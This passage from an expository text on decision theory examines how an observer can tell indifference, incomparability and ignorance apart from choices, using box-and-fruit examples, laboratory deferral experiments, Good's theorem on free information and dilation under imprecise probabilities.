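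These objections are strong against versions of the view that require full information about whole lives. They do not undermine more modest versions, because learning what is in a box does not turn someone into a different person. But a modest version must still specify which facts are relevant, and that depends partly on what the agent cares about. The colour of the lids is irrelevant to Ann but might matter a great deal to someone who collects red boxes.

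### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues object that preference purification makes sense only if people contain an "inner rational agent", with stable and complete preferences, trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell. No psychological theory supports this picture. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had already complained that economists explain irrational choices psychologically but treat rational ones as needing no explanation.

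They illustrate the objection with Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is more prominently displayed. SuperReasoner is like Joe, except that he has perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control. He knows exactly what fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But he may find that nothing in this information determines how much weight to give to health and how much to enjoyment. Like Joe, he still feels drawn to whatever is at the front, and taking it would not violate any principle of good reasoning. Removing Joe's errors would therefore not necessarily give him a stable preference.

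Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, disputes the charge that purified preferences have no psychological basis. He thinks we can sometimes identify them from what we know about the actual person. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, we can say that he would prefer fruit without supposing that there is a more rational agent inside him. Hausman also suggests using experiments that present the options without bias to identify people's preferences.

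*'On the Econ within'*, a reply by Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), adds different details to the story. Joe also values small pleasures and thinks there is a place in life for spontaneity. When he looks at his waistline in the mirror, he regrets the cake. But if he had been in the cafeteria without enough money for cake, he would have regretted having to eat fruit. We could ask Joe which of these situations best represents his true self, but his answer might depend on where he was when we asked. Unbiased experiments are also hard to design. Asking someone to choose between two options and asking her to put a price on each both seem fair, but for some pairs of options the two methods give systematically different results.

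Hausman is right that a claim about what Joe would choose does not require a hidden agent who already chooses it. Joe would speak French if he had grown up in Paris, but that doesn't mean there is a French speaker inside him. A defender can also treat rationality as a standard for whether Joe's attitudes fit together, rather than as a mental process he could carry out. But Joe could meet that standard by giving up either cake or the regret, so Infante and colleagues are right that nothing guarantees a single answer. This is a serious problem for economists who need a complete ranking for everybody. It is less serious for the ideal-conditions view itself, which allows that Joe may have no settled preference between cake and fruit.

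Sometimes a person has to decide for somebody else. For example, a doctor treating an unconscious patient may have only the patient's inconsistent answers to an old survey to guide her. Infante and colleagues don't object to the doctor adjusting the answers to make them consistent, as long as she regards this as "regularising" the data and doesn't claim to have discovered what the patient really wanted.

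### Choices across many realistic conditions

We can ask how an agent's choices vary across many realistic conditions instead of looking for one ideal set. Under this approach, called conditional revealed preference, a claim about what somebody wants should predict both what she does now and what she would do if she had different information or expected other people to behave differently.

Suppose a woman stays at the office until eight every evening. Her choices seem to show that she prefers work to going home. But she might leave at five if her colleagues did, or if her manager announced that promotions would not depend on hours. If so, she probably stays because of what she expects others to do or think. Either change could happen, so an observer may be able to check whether she would leave earlier. But nobody can calculate what she would do if she knew everything. Even if somebody could,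 the answer might not predict what she would do with slightly more information and her ordinary limitations.

This approach also deals better with preferences that depend on circumstances. *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference* gives the example of someone who might prefer oranges only because she has eaten apples all week. She may also be wrong today about which fruit she will want tomorrow. Her answer to one hypothetical question would be misleading, so it is better to follow her preferences over time. An observer of Joe could likewise record how his choices depend on hunger, the display and what he has just been thinking about, without calling the mirror or the cafeteria the ideal place to choose.

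The disadvantage is that the observer can't get a ranking from a record of how Joe's choices vary until she decides which variations come from his preferences and which from his mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that more observations alone cannot settle this, so she still needs something like the principle of humanity.

### How the view relates to charity

Charity and the ideal-conditions view are complementary ways of dealing with an agent's unknown beliefs. A charitable interpreter infers what the agent probably believed when it made the observed choices. Someone who applies the ideal-conditions view looks for choices the agent makes with true beliefs, so there is less to infer. Both methods concern how the agent would act on other evidence, and Lewis's formula for fit covers all possible evidence, including the sight of an open box.

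An agent's choice can still differ from its preference, because an observer controls what she shows the agent but not what it believes as a result. With the lids open, Eve, who wants the orange but mistakes apples for oranges, takes the apple just as Ann does. Eve is not in ideal conditions, since she has a false belief about what is in front of her, but nobody could discover this from her choice. An observer has to assume that an open box informs people in the normal way, which is a charitable assumption.

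## Indifference, incomparability and ignorance

A shopper who wants one can of soup takes it from the middle of a row of identical cans. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser used cases like this in their 1977 paper "Picking and Choosing". As Sunstein explains in *Picking vs. Choosing*, they held that people *choose* when differences in their preferences determine what they take, and *pick* when they are indifferent and take something anyway. Ullmann-Margalit thought picking was everywhere, especially in commercial societies, where life would be much harder if people tried to choose every time.

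Indifference is only one reason for picking. An agent's choice can look arbitrary because it is in any of three states:

- **Indifference.** The shopper ranks the cans exactly equal, so a sticker taking a penny off one of them would give her a reason to take it.
- **Incomparability.** Farah may keep either her grandmother's letters, which are in the red box, or a ring her grandfather made, which is in the blue one. The lids are open, and she knows both things well. She can't rank them, even as equal, and £5 added to either would not help.
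- **Ignorance.** The agent ranks the outcomes but does not know which option leads to which. Dev badly wants the apple and has no idea which box it is in.

Farah and Dev may both take the red box, much as the shopper took a can from the middle. An observer who reads these choices as preferences can do harm. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) imagines three residents choosing between planting trees and building a playground. One prefers the trees. The other two are indifferent and happen to name the playground, so it wins two votes to one even though nobody prefers it.

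### The small-improvement test

In 1954 Leonard Savage suggested using small sums of money to tell indifference from preference. If someone is indifferent between two options, adding any bonus to one of them, however small, should make her choose it. If she strictly prefers one option, a small enough bonus on the other should not change her choice.

Danan (2006), in *Revealed preference and indifferent selection*, turned this suggestion into a theorem. He distinguishes what an agent chooses from what it likes, and makes three assumptions. The agent always chooses an option that it likes strictly better. Its likings are continuous, so if it likes *a* strictly better than *b*, it still does after a small enough change to either. They are also nonsatiated, meaning that very close to any option there is another that the agent likes better, such as the same thing with a little extra money. These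 assumptions imply that the agent likes *a* at least as much as *b* if and only if it would choose *a* itself, or options as close to *a* as we please, over *b*.

Suppose that a woman always takes the basket with more fruit in total and breaks ties by taking the one with more apples. She takes 3 kg of apples and 1 kg of oranges over 2 kg of each. She might care about the total and also, a little, about apples; she might care only about the total and use apples to break ties; or she might care about nothing and simply follow a rule. If we add a single gram of oranges to the second basket, she switches to it. Continuity rules out the first explanation, because if she really preferred the first basket for its extra apples, such a small change would not have reversed her choice. Nonsatiation rules out the last. She therefore cares only about the total, and her choice between the original baskets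 was picking.

No experimenter can offer an infinitely small bonus, so someone who switches for a penny may still have preferred the original option by less than a penny's worth. This limitation hardly matters, but a greater one is that Danan assumes the agent can compare any two options, which rules out cases like Farah's.

Without that assumption, the same test can reveal incomparability. Farah has no preference between the letters and the ring, or between the letters with £5 and the ring. But she would always take the letters with £5 over the letters alone. If she were indifferent in both comparisons with the ring, she would rank all three options equally and would not care about the £5. Since she does care, she can't be indifferent in both.

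This reasoning assumes that indifference is transitive. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) derive the exact rationality conditions under which such arguments reveal incomplete preferences. They conclude that the arguments need not make rational choice impossible, and would do so only if the agent's ranking were complete.

Indifference may fail to be transitive because people overlook small differences. *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2022) uses a model based on work by R. Duncan Luce, in which a person notices a difference in utility only if it exceeds a threshold δ. Suppose δ is 2, the letters are worth 0 to Farah, the ring is worth 1.5, and the bonus is worth 2.5. She notices that the letters with the bonus are better than the letters alone, because the difference is 2.5. But she doesn't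 notice the difference of 1.5 between the ring and the letters, or the difference of 1 between the letters with the bonus and the ring. She therefore behaves as if the letters and the ring were incomparable, although each has a definite value for her.

An observer can test this explanation by moving the bonus to the ring, which is then worth 4 more than the letters. If the ring alone is worth *d* more than the letters and the bonus is worth *b*, the option with the bonus leads by *b* − *d* when the bonus is on the letters and by *b* + *d* when it is on the ring. The two leads add up to 2*b*. If Farah notices the bonus by itself, *b* is greater than δ, so at least one lead must also be greater than δ. A fixed threshold therefore can't explain why she ignores the bonus in both positions. A threshold that is higher for unlike things could explain it, and people quite plausibly find it harder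 to compare letters with rings than to compare sums of money.

### How ignorance affects the test

Ignorance alone doesn't necessarily make an agent insensitive to a bonus. If Dev thinks the apple is equally likely to be in either box, adding a penny to the red one is enough to make him take it. He therefore passes the small-improvement test, as does Carla, who likes both fruits equally. If he thinks the apple is slightly more likely to be in the red box, he will reliably take that one, and his choice won't look arbitrary.

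The result changes if Dev has no definite probability. Suppose he can say only that the probability *p* of the apple's being in the red box is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7. As before, the apple is worth 10 to him and the orange nothing, so

EU(red) − EU(blue) = (2*p* − 1) × 10,

which lies anywhere between −4 and 4. A bonus worth 0.1 on the red box moves this range to between −3.9 and 4.1. The economist Truman Bewley proposed that such an agent prefers an option only if it is better according to every probability in the range. By this rule, Dev has no preference for the red box until the bonus is worth more than 4. He responds to small bonuses just as Farah does, even though he has a strong preference between the fruits.

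*Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella 2012) distinguishes indecisiveness in beliefs from indecisiveness in tastes. An agent who is indecisive only in beliefs has one utility function and a set of probability functions. An agent who is indecisive only in tastes has one probability function and a set of utility functions, each representing a way of weighing the outcomes. In both models, the agent prefers *x* to *y* only if *x* has the higher expected utility according to every function in the set. Ok and colleagues show that, under two standard conditions, an agent's preferences fit at least one of the two models exactly when they satisfy a weakened form of completeness.

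An observer can tell the two conditions apart by offering outcomes with known chances. Dev would readily prefer a 60 per cent chance of the apple to a 50 per cent chance, with the orange as the alternative in both cases. Farah already knows what she would get and still can't decide. Some choices involve both conditions. A patient may not know how likely an operation is to succeed, and may also be unable to weigh a longer life against a more comfortable one.

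### Whether incomparability is hidden uncertainty

Perhaps Farah is more like Dev than she realises. Donald Regan argued in 1997 that any two options are comparable in value, so when we can't rank them, we are merely uncertain which is better. Joseph Raz had taken the opposite view in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), where he argued that two good careers, such as those of a lawyer and a clarinettist, could be incommensurable. He thought the mark of this was that one option could be improved without becoming better than the other. Ruth Chang argued in 2002 that such options are comparable but "on a par", a relation distinct from being better, worse or equal. An agent who ranked two options this way would still respond to small bonuses just as Farah does.

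Regan, Raz and Chang wrote mainly about which options *are* better, whereas Farah's preferences concern how she ranks them. Their dispute still matters for interpreting her, because she might be uncertain which option is better by her own standards.

The epistemic reading, on which she is merely uncertain, is simple and often plausible. A student who doesn't know whether law or music would suit her will be just as unsure after a law firm raises its salary offer by £100. People in this position sometimes find out later which career was better for them, and it is natural to think there was an answer all along. Regan also objected to Raz's idea that a person can simply will one option when her reasons favour neither, because he thought such a choice would be unintelligible even to the person making it.

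Chang replied with the example of someone who tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and judges that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better to her than the first one, but still not better than the coffee. She can hardly be ignorant of some further fact about how the drinks taste to her. A defender of the epistemic reading can say that people sometimes misjudge their own tastes, but it seems a stretch to say that they must do so in every such case.

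The epistemic reading also has trouble explaining behaviour. Suppose Farah thinks it equally likely that the letters are better by 10 and that the ring is better by 10. The two then have the same expected value, so a £5 bonus on either should decide her choice. If she thinks the letters are more likely to be better, she should take them every time. To explain why neither bonus decides her choice, Regan's defender has to add that she has no definite probabilities, or that she doesn't act on expected value. Either could be true, but then uncertainty about which option is better doesn't fully explain her behaviour.

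### Incomparable options in closed boxes

Caspar Hare's "Take the Sugar" (2010) is about choosing between incomparable options without seeing which is which. Suppose somebody tosses a coin to decide which box gets the letters and which gets the ring, closes both lids, and puts £1 on top of the red box. Should Farah take the red box?

One argument says that she should. Suppose she is torn between two ways of weighing her options. On one, the letters are worth 10 and the ring 4, and on the other it is the reverse. The £1 is worth 0.1. On both weighings,

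EU(red) = ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 + 0.1 = 7.1,

whereas the blue box is worth 7. Farah can't decide between the weighings, but she doesn't need to, because both favour the red box.

The opposing argument is based on what she would prefer if she looked inside the boxes. If the letters are in the red box, she has no preference between the letters with £1 and the ring. If the ring is in the red box, she has no preference between the ring with £1 and the letters. She therefore already knows that she would not prefer the red box if she were fully informed, so it is hard to see why she should prefer it now. Hare favoured taking the money, which seems right because she has one clear reason to take the red box and no comparable reason to take the blue one.

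If Hare is right, closing the lids has opposite effects on Farah and on the version of Dev who has no definite probabilities. A pound settles Farah's choice only when the lids are closed. Dev may ignore the pound when the lids are closed, but when they are open he takes the apple.

Hare's case is also awkward for the ideal-conditions view. Farah reliably takes the red box and has a good reason to, but she would not reliably take it if she were informed. A defender can reply that the view is about preferences between outcomes, such as having the letters and having the ring, rather than between closed boxes. On this reply, her choice of the red box shows only that she likes money.

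### What larger menus reveal

In *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, Eliaz and Ok (2006) showed that an observer who sees only choices can sometimes distinguish indifference from incomparability, if we relax the weak axiom of revealed preference. The observer must know every option on a menu that the agent would be willing to take. An agent is indifferent between *x* and *y* only if, whenever both are available, it is willing to take both or neither. It finds them incomparable only if it is willing to take one but not the other on some menu, and is willing to take the rejected one on another menu that contains both.

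A small bonus can produce this pattern:

| Menu | What an indifferent agent would take | What an agent who can't compare *x* and *y* would take |
|---|---|---|
| *x*, *y* | Either | Either |
| *x*, *x* with a bonus, *y* | Only *x* with a bonus | *x* with a bonus, or *y* |

On the second menu, the indifferent agent rejects both *x* and *y*. Farah would reject the plain letters, because the letters with £5 are clearly better, but she would still be willing to take the ring. On the first menu, she would have been willing to take the letters, so she has violated the weak axiom. But her choices are not unreasonable.

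The method is better at detecting incomparability than indifference. Gerasimou points out that an observer can always reinterpret an agent who seems indifferent as one who can't compare the options. This works because two options may be incomparable even if anything the agent prefers to one is also preferred to the other.

Michael Mandler proposed a test based on trades. Farah, who has no preference either way, might exchange the letters and £5 for the ring, and later exchange the ring for the letters alone. She would then be £5 poorer, although she never gave up anything for something she ranked lower. An indifferent agent could not lose money this way, because it would refuse the first trade. If a series of trades between unranked options leaves an agent with something better or worse than it had at the start, at least two of those options must be incomparable for it. Otherwise, the agent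 may have been indifferent throughout.

An agent may also refuse to choose. The economist Thomas Schelling once went to a bookshop to buy an encyclopedia, found two attractive ones, couldn't decide between them and bought neither. He would have bought either if it had been the only one there. Gerasimou (2015), in *Indecisiveness, Undesirability and Overload Revealed Through Rational Choice Deferral*, models such people as taking an option only if they rank it at least as high as every other available option. In this model, someone who is indifferent between two encyclopedias will take one, but someone who can't compare them will take neither while both are available. We can therefore distinguish indifference from incomparability even if the choices the person does make are consistent.

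People also put off choices because no option is good enough or because there are too many. But someone who finds the options unattractive should also refuse each one when it is offered alone, and someone who feels overwhelmed should have more trouble with complex menus than with simple ones. Neither explanation fits Schelling, who had only two options and liked both.

### When the same agent chooses differently each time

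Most observers don't know every option an agent would be willing to take, but they may see it choose from the same menu repeatedly. Ok and Tserenjigmid consider three explanations for choices that vary. If the variation comes from indifference, the agent has a complete ranking and randomises among the highest-ranked options. If it comes from indecision, the agent's ranking is incomplete, and it randomises among the options that nothing else on the menu beats. If it comes from experimentation, the agent knows what it likes best and usually takes it, but occasionally tries other options, the worse ones less often. A diner who usually orders the curry but sometimes tries the fish might be experimenting.

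In one of their examples, an agent takes *x* over *y* half the time and *x* over *z* half the time, but always takes *y* over *z*. Indifference can't explain this, because an agent indifferent between *x* and *y* and between *x* and *z* would also have to be indifferent between *y* and *z*. The pattern makes sense if *x* is the ring, *y* is the letters with £5, and *z* is the letters alone.

Passing the test for indifference proves much less than failing it. Suppose someone takes *x* over *y* 99 times out of 100. She might be indifferent and have a tie-breaking habit that strongly favours *x*, but more likely she prefers *x* and occasionally slips. The test can't distinguish these cases because it depends only on whether a probability is above zero. The noisy-rationality formula gives every option some chance, so any agent that follows it passes as indifferent among all its options, and also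 passes the test for experimentation. Ok and Tserenjigmid set aside mistakes and changing tastes, which an observer of real people can't do. The observer also never sees the probabilities themselves, and an agent that hasn't taken *z* in 20 attempts may still take it on the next.

### Offering a bonus, a delay or a coin toss

An observer who can change the offer can better distinguish the three states. The table assumes that the agent has taken one of two options without any clear reason. It has two rows for ignorance because agents with definite probabilities respond differently from those without them.

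| State | A small bonus on one option | A delay at a small cost | A coin toss to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Takes the option with the bonus, whichever it is | Refuses | Accepts if it is free, but won't pay |
| Incomparability | May still take either | May accept, to think it over or avoid deciding | May accept, and may pay to avoid deciding |
| Ignorance, with the expected utilities tied | Takes the option with the bonus, whichever it is | Accepts if it expects to learn enough to justify the cost | Accepts if it is free, but won't pay |
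| Ignorance, without definite probabilities | May still take either | Accepts if it expects to learn enough to justify the cost | May accept, and may pay to make the odds definite |

The last entry needs explaining. If Dev tosses a fair coin to choose his box, his chance of getting the apple is ½ × *p* + ½ × (1 − *p*) = ½, whatever *p* is. The toss turns unknown odds into known ones, and someone who dislikes unknown odds might pay for that.

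No single column separates all the states. A bonus distinguishes Farah from Carla but not from the Dev who has no definite probabilities, and a delay distinguishes Dev from Carla but not necessarily from Farah. The predictions also assume that the agent has no other motives. Someone may refuse a free coin toss because she thinks it is a silly way to decide about her grandmother's letters, or accept a delay because she is tired. Combining several tests is therefore safer than relying on one.

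### Laboratory evidence

In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) had participants choose between lotteries and sums of money. Participants could commit to one option and get a small bonus, in the form of slightly better prizes or slightly more cash, or they could keep both options open and decide a week later without the bonus. An indifferent person should commit and take the bonus. Enough participants gave it up for Danan and Ziegelmeyer to conclude that preferences were significantly incomplete. But their design doesn't rule out ignorance, since someone might wait because she will know by next week whether she needs the cash.

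In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) tested whether forcing people to choose makes their choices less consistent. In two experiments, participants saw all 26 possible menus of two or more headsets from a set of five. One group had to choose from every menu, while the other could select "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the computer picked one menu for each participant, who then had to make a final choice from it. One participant in four won the headset they chose. In the second experiment, winners started with £8 and lost 50p if they had deferred at that menu, or £6 if they changed an earlier choice.

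Of the 154 participants who were free to defer, about a third did so at least once, and these people deferred at nearly half of the menus. Among all 154, 71 per cent never violated the weak axiom, compared with 57 per cent of the 128 who had to choose. This comparison favours the first group, because someone who makes fewer choices has fewer chances to contradict herself. Costa-Gomes and colleagues therefore simulated people choosing at random from the menus at which each participant had chosen, and subtracted the proportion who were consistent by chance. This reduced the difference from 14 percentage points to about 4.

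Their personality questionnaire provides stronger evidence. Among participants who had to choose, 70 per cent of the most decisive third were perfectly consistent, but only 47 per cent of the most indecisive third. Among those who could defer, the figures were 72 and 78 per cent. Forcing people to choose seems to have reduced consistency mainly among those who find decisions difficult, as we should expect if their inconsistent choices involved options they couldn't compare.

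Some deferrals probably had other causes. In the first experiment, 58 people deferred at least once when the menu contained only one headset, with nothing to compare it to. Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded them, although the main results didn't depend on this. Participants in that experiment could also try on the headsets before their final choice, so they may have deferred to learn more. In the second experiment, participants got no new information, yet they deferred at a similar number of menus (an average of 4.8, compared with 3.8 in the first). This suggests that curiosity wasn't the main reason, but deferring also cost less in the second experiment (50p instead of £1).

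A similar experiment by Gerasimou let participants select several options at once, so that they could express indifference as well as indecision. Each group had 141 people, who faced 50 menus of two, three or four options, each a pair of gift cards worth £20 in total. A participant who selected everything on a menu got one of its options at random if that menu counted. An indifferent person loses nothing by doing this, but anyone who likes some of the options less risks getting one of those. Members of one group could also defer, which reduced their cash payment from £2.40 to £2.10. Going back on an earlier choice reduced it to £1.20.

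The latest version of Gerasimou's *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2026) reports that three models together explain about 55 per cent of participants well. Maximising a complete ranking best explains 33 per cent, and the two models with incomplete preferences best explain the other 22 per cent. The incomplete preferences often showed the predicted difference between indifference and indecision, which nobody had documented before.

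Gerasimou analysed 138 people who had to choose and 135 who could defer. Incomplete preferences best explained the choices of 16 people in the first group and 44 in the second. If the groups were alike to begin with, many people in the first group probably had incomplete preferences that their choices could not reveal. Only 5 people in the first group were perfectly consistent, compared with 17 in the second. Simulated people choosing at random from the same menus were almost never consistent, so luck doesn't explain the consistency of these people.

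People who had to choose also tended to take options nearer the top of the list, so some of them may have settled difficult choices by position. Researchers look for this kind of order effect in language models too. People who could defer did so on 12 per cent of two-option menus but only 4 per cent of four-option menus, whereas we should expect more deferral on the longer menus if their length were overwhelming people.

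Costa-Gomes and colleagues also describe a study by Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl in which participants could choose a lottery with known odds, choose a bet with unknown odds for the same two sums of money, or let a random device decide. Half of them used the device more than once in a sequence of choices, which complete preferences could not explain. In a follow-up experiment, about half of these repeat users were never willing to pay a small amount for the device, and about a third always were. Cettolin and Riedl concluded that the first group were indecisive in their beliefs, while the second liked randomising for its own sake. We therefore learn more about why people randomise by charging for the device than by offering it free.

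Some indecision disappears with practice. When Gerasimou analysed the two halves of his experiment separately, 17 of the 74 well-explained people who could defer seemed to have incomplete preferences in the first half and complete ones in the second. Another 8 changed the other way, and only 15 were best explained by the same model in both halves and overall. Any one person's classification is therefore much less certain than the totals. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) reports a clearer trend in an experiment where people chose repeatedly from the same menus of lotteries and could again defer at a small cost. By the end, 57.5 per cent of them chose as though they had a complete ranking without ties, nearly twice as many as at the beginning, and they also decided faster. They received no feedback between rounds, so they must have settled their preferences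 by thinking about the lotteries or getting used to them.

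## When an arbitrary choice is evidence of missing information

Dev picks between the closed boxes, but he would take the apple every time if somebody opened the lids. His case suggests an argument that starts from an arbitrary choice and ends with a conclusion about what the agent knows:

1. The agent cares about the possible outcomes, so it ranks some above others.
2. The options lead to different outcomes.
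3. An informed agent that cared about the outcomes would reliably choose the better option.
4. This agent does not reliably choose either option.
5. Therefore, it probably lacks information about the options.

If all four premises are true, the agent certainly lacks information. The conclusion includes the word "probably" because an observer is seldom sure of the premises. If any rival explanation of the choice is correct, at least one premise is false.

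### Where the premises fail

The shopper who takes a can of soup from the middle of the row lacks no relevant fact, because every can would give her the same soup. Carla's boxes hold different fruits, but she likes them equally, so she doesn't care which she gets. An observer who knows no more than the agent can misjudge such cases. If one of the cans has spoiled and nobody can tell from the outside, the shopper behaves exactly the same way, but now she is picking because she lacks information.

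Trivial stakes are a more awkward case. A supermarket shopper would rather join the queue that is ten seconds faster, and could identify it by counting the items in every basket, but she doesn't bother. The conclusion that she lacks information is true, but only because the information isn't worth the trouble of getting. She also may not use information she already has. If she can see that one apple is slightly bigger than another, she may still take whichever is nearer, and then the third premise is false.

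The third premise also fails when neither outcome is better by the agent's own standards. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield imagine someone who can save her mother from a flood or her father from an avalanche, but not both. Like Farah, she can't rank the two outcomes, and adding a small bonus to one would not make her prefer it. Nobody would say she doesn't care, and more facts about floods or avalanches might not help her. Bales and colleagues think trivial choices, such as between bowling and a picnic, can have the same structure.

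An observer can easily mistake an arbitrary choice for an error. When developers train language models, they often ask people which of two answers they prefer and don't let them say that they can't compare the two. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that someone who can't compare the answers may choose at random and reverse her choice on another day. They prove that she will then look like someone of limited rationality to a machine that infers her preferences from her choices.

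People also vary their choices on purpose. *Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) reports an experiment on choice under uncertainty that found three sources of deliberate randomisation: indifference, incomplete preferences and hedging (spreading one's choices to avoid depending on a single result). A person who hedges is responding to uncertainty with a plan, so her varied choices are not simply a failure to find the better option.

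A faulty choice mechanism makes the third premise false in a different way. A man who knows where the apple is and wants it may fail to take it because he has a bad tremor or is working a mechanical arm that often swings the wrong way. Someone who always takes the left-hand box out of habit will also seem to choose fruit at random if the observer keeps swapping the boxes. The observer can detect the habit by recording positions as well as fruits.

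Finally, an observer can be wrong about the fourth premise. A woman who likes variety and so eats an apple one day and an orange the next has split her choices evenly, but we could predict every one of them.

### Indifference between gambles and between outcomes

Each box has an expected value of 5 for both Dev and Carla. Dev is indifferent between the boxes only because he doesn't know which one is worth 10 to him and which is worth nothing. Carla would be indifferent even if she knew what was in them, since each fruit is worth 5 to her.

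To separate the two cases, an observer can charge the agent for a look inside. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, gives the standard formula for what perfect information is worth. It is the expected value of choosing after learning the facts, minus the expected value of the best choice without them:

value of looking = E[max *u*(*a*)] − max E[*u*(*a*)],

where E means the expected value and the maximum runs over the available options *a*. When one box is worth 10 and the other nothing, an agent that looks will always get 10, so looking is worth 10 − 5 = 5. When both are worth 5, looking is worth 5 − 5 = 0. Dev would therefore pay anything up to 5 to look, and Carla would pay nothing.

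If an agent assigns probability *p* to the red box being the good one, looking is worth 10 times the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. Ann, who puts the probability at 0.8, would pay up to 2 to look. Such an agent values looking most when *p* is 0.5, which is when its choice between the boxes is most arbitrary.

An agent who refuses to pay for information may still prefer one outcome to another. A shopper who doesn't suspect that any can has spoiled will pay nothing to have the cans tested, although she would care very much about the result. Charging for information reveals only the ignorance that agents are aware of. To detect the rest, an observer has to give them the information and see whether their choices change.

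### Good's theorem on free information

It seems that a sensible agent should always accept free information. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved this for agents that maximise expected utility and update their beliefs by conditionalisation. Getting free evidence before choosing never lowers such an agent's expected utility, and raises it if the evidence might change the choice. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of Good's argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a neglected 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

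The example of Ann and the witness who is right nine times out of ten shows how the proof works. Ann thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the apple is in the red box, so she expects the witness to say "red" 74 per cent of the time and "blue" 26 per cent. The table gives the expected utility of her options after each report, and the average over both reports.

| | Witness says "red" | Witness says "blue" | Average |
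|---|---|---|---|
| Take red | 9.73 | 3.08 | 8 |
| Take blue | 0.27 | 6.92 | 2 |
| Take the better box | 9.73 | 6.92 | 9 |

If Ann chooses without listening, her best choice is the red box, which averages 8. If she listens first, she can take the better box after each report and average 9, so the witness is worth 1 to her. Bradley and Steele (2016) state the general point in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* that the average of the maximums is always at least as high as the maximum average. The witness is worth 4 to Dev, who starts with no idea where the apple is. To someone already 95 per cent sure that it was in the red box, the witness would be worth nothing, since she would take the red box even after hearing "blue".

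The theorem concerns what an agent should expect before it gets the evidence. Ann is therefore right to listen, even if she then hears "blue" and her expected utility falls from 8 to about 6.9.

The theorem also depends on several conditions. Learning the evidence must not change the value of the outcomes. Bradley and Steele mention a friend who offers to reveal the end of a novel or the details of a surprise party. A reader who covers her ears cares about the ending and doesn't know it, but she has a good reason to refuse. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, list further conditions, including that the agent's choice must not affect which facts are true and that the agent must be able to rely on itself to carry out its plans. Other people's reactions can also make information harmful. If a collector openly has a painting examined by an expert, the seller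 may raise the price.

An observer therefore shouldn't assume that an agent that turns down free information is indifferent to it. The agent may think that the information wouldn't change its choice or that getting it would do harm.

### When evidence makes probabilities less definite

Good's theorem fails for some agents that have a range of probabilities instead of a single one. In an example from Bradley and Steele, two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how the colours are divided between the urns. Somebody tosses a fair coin to select an urn and draws a marble from it. The probability that the marble is black is one half, however the colours are divided. A bet that wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white is therefore worth ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1.

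Now suppose the agent can find out which urn the coin selected. It has no idea how many black marbles are in either urn, so after finding out, it can say only that the probability of black is somewhere between 0 and 1. This widening is called dilation, and it happens whichever urn was selected. The bet is now worth anything from −1 to 3. If the agent always chooses the option with the best worst case, a rule known as gamma-maximin, it will refuse the bet and get nothing. An agent that foresees this will pay any amount below 1 to avoid learning which urn was selected.

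Paying to stay ignorant looks irrational, and Bradley and Steele see gamma-maximin's support for it as a reason to reject that rule. They favour a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if some other option is better under every probability in the range. Under this rule the agent may pay to avoid free evidence but never has to. This is a reasonable compromise, though Bradley and Steele themselves find such a payment hard to justify.

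The difficulty comes partly from making the agent decide again after it gets the information. Iskandar instead measures the value of information to an agent that can choose a whole plan in advance. One such plan, betting on whichever urn the coin selects, is worth 1. The agent can always choose a plan that ignores the information, so having it can't make the agent's best plan worse.

A full look inside the boxes settles which fruit is where, so it doesn't cause dilation. But an observer still can't infer the strength of an agent's preference directly from the price it will pay for a look. Take the version of Dev who thinks the probability that the apple is in the red box is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7. For any single probability in that range, a look is worth between 3 and 5. If Dev follows gamma-maximin, however, either box is worth only 3 to him without a look, and he would get 10 with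 one, so he would pay up to 7. Iskandar proves that under this rule the value of information can lie outside the range given by the single probabilities, as it does here. Dev's price falls to 5 if he can toss a fair coin to choose his box, since the coin guarantees him an even chance of the apple.

### Comparing the explanations

Suppose an observer watches someone choose between a red and a blue box ten times. Each time, a coin decides which box gets the apple and which gets the orange, and the chooser doesn't see what she has won until the end. She takes each colour five times. If she picks at random, the probability of this result is

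252 / 1,024 ≈ 0.246,

because 252 of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten choices contain five of each colour. It doesn't matter why she is picking. The probability is the same whether she likes the fruits equally or longs for the apple and has no idea where it is. The 5–5 split therefore leaves the observer's opinion about the two explanations exactly where it was, and a thousand more choices of this kind would not help.

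The observer now labels each box with its contents. Suppose someone who prefers the apple would take it 95 per cent of the time when she knows which box it is in. (In the noisy-rationality formula, this means β times the difference in utility is about 3.) If she takes the apple nine times out of ten, the probability of that result is 10 × 0.95⁹ × 0.05 ≈ 0.315 if she prefers the apple and 10 / 1,024 ≈ 0.0098 if she is indifferent. The result favours the preference by about 32 to 1. If the labelled choices still split 5–5, the probability is 252 × 0.95⁵ × 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00006 if she prefers the apple and 0.246 if she is indifferent. This result favours indifference by about 4,000 to 1.

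| Explanation | 5–5 without labels | 9 apples out of 10 with labels | 5–5 with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the apple but didn't know where it was | 0.246 | 0.315 | 0.00006 |
| Likes the two fruits equally | 0.246 | 0.0098 | 0.246 |
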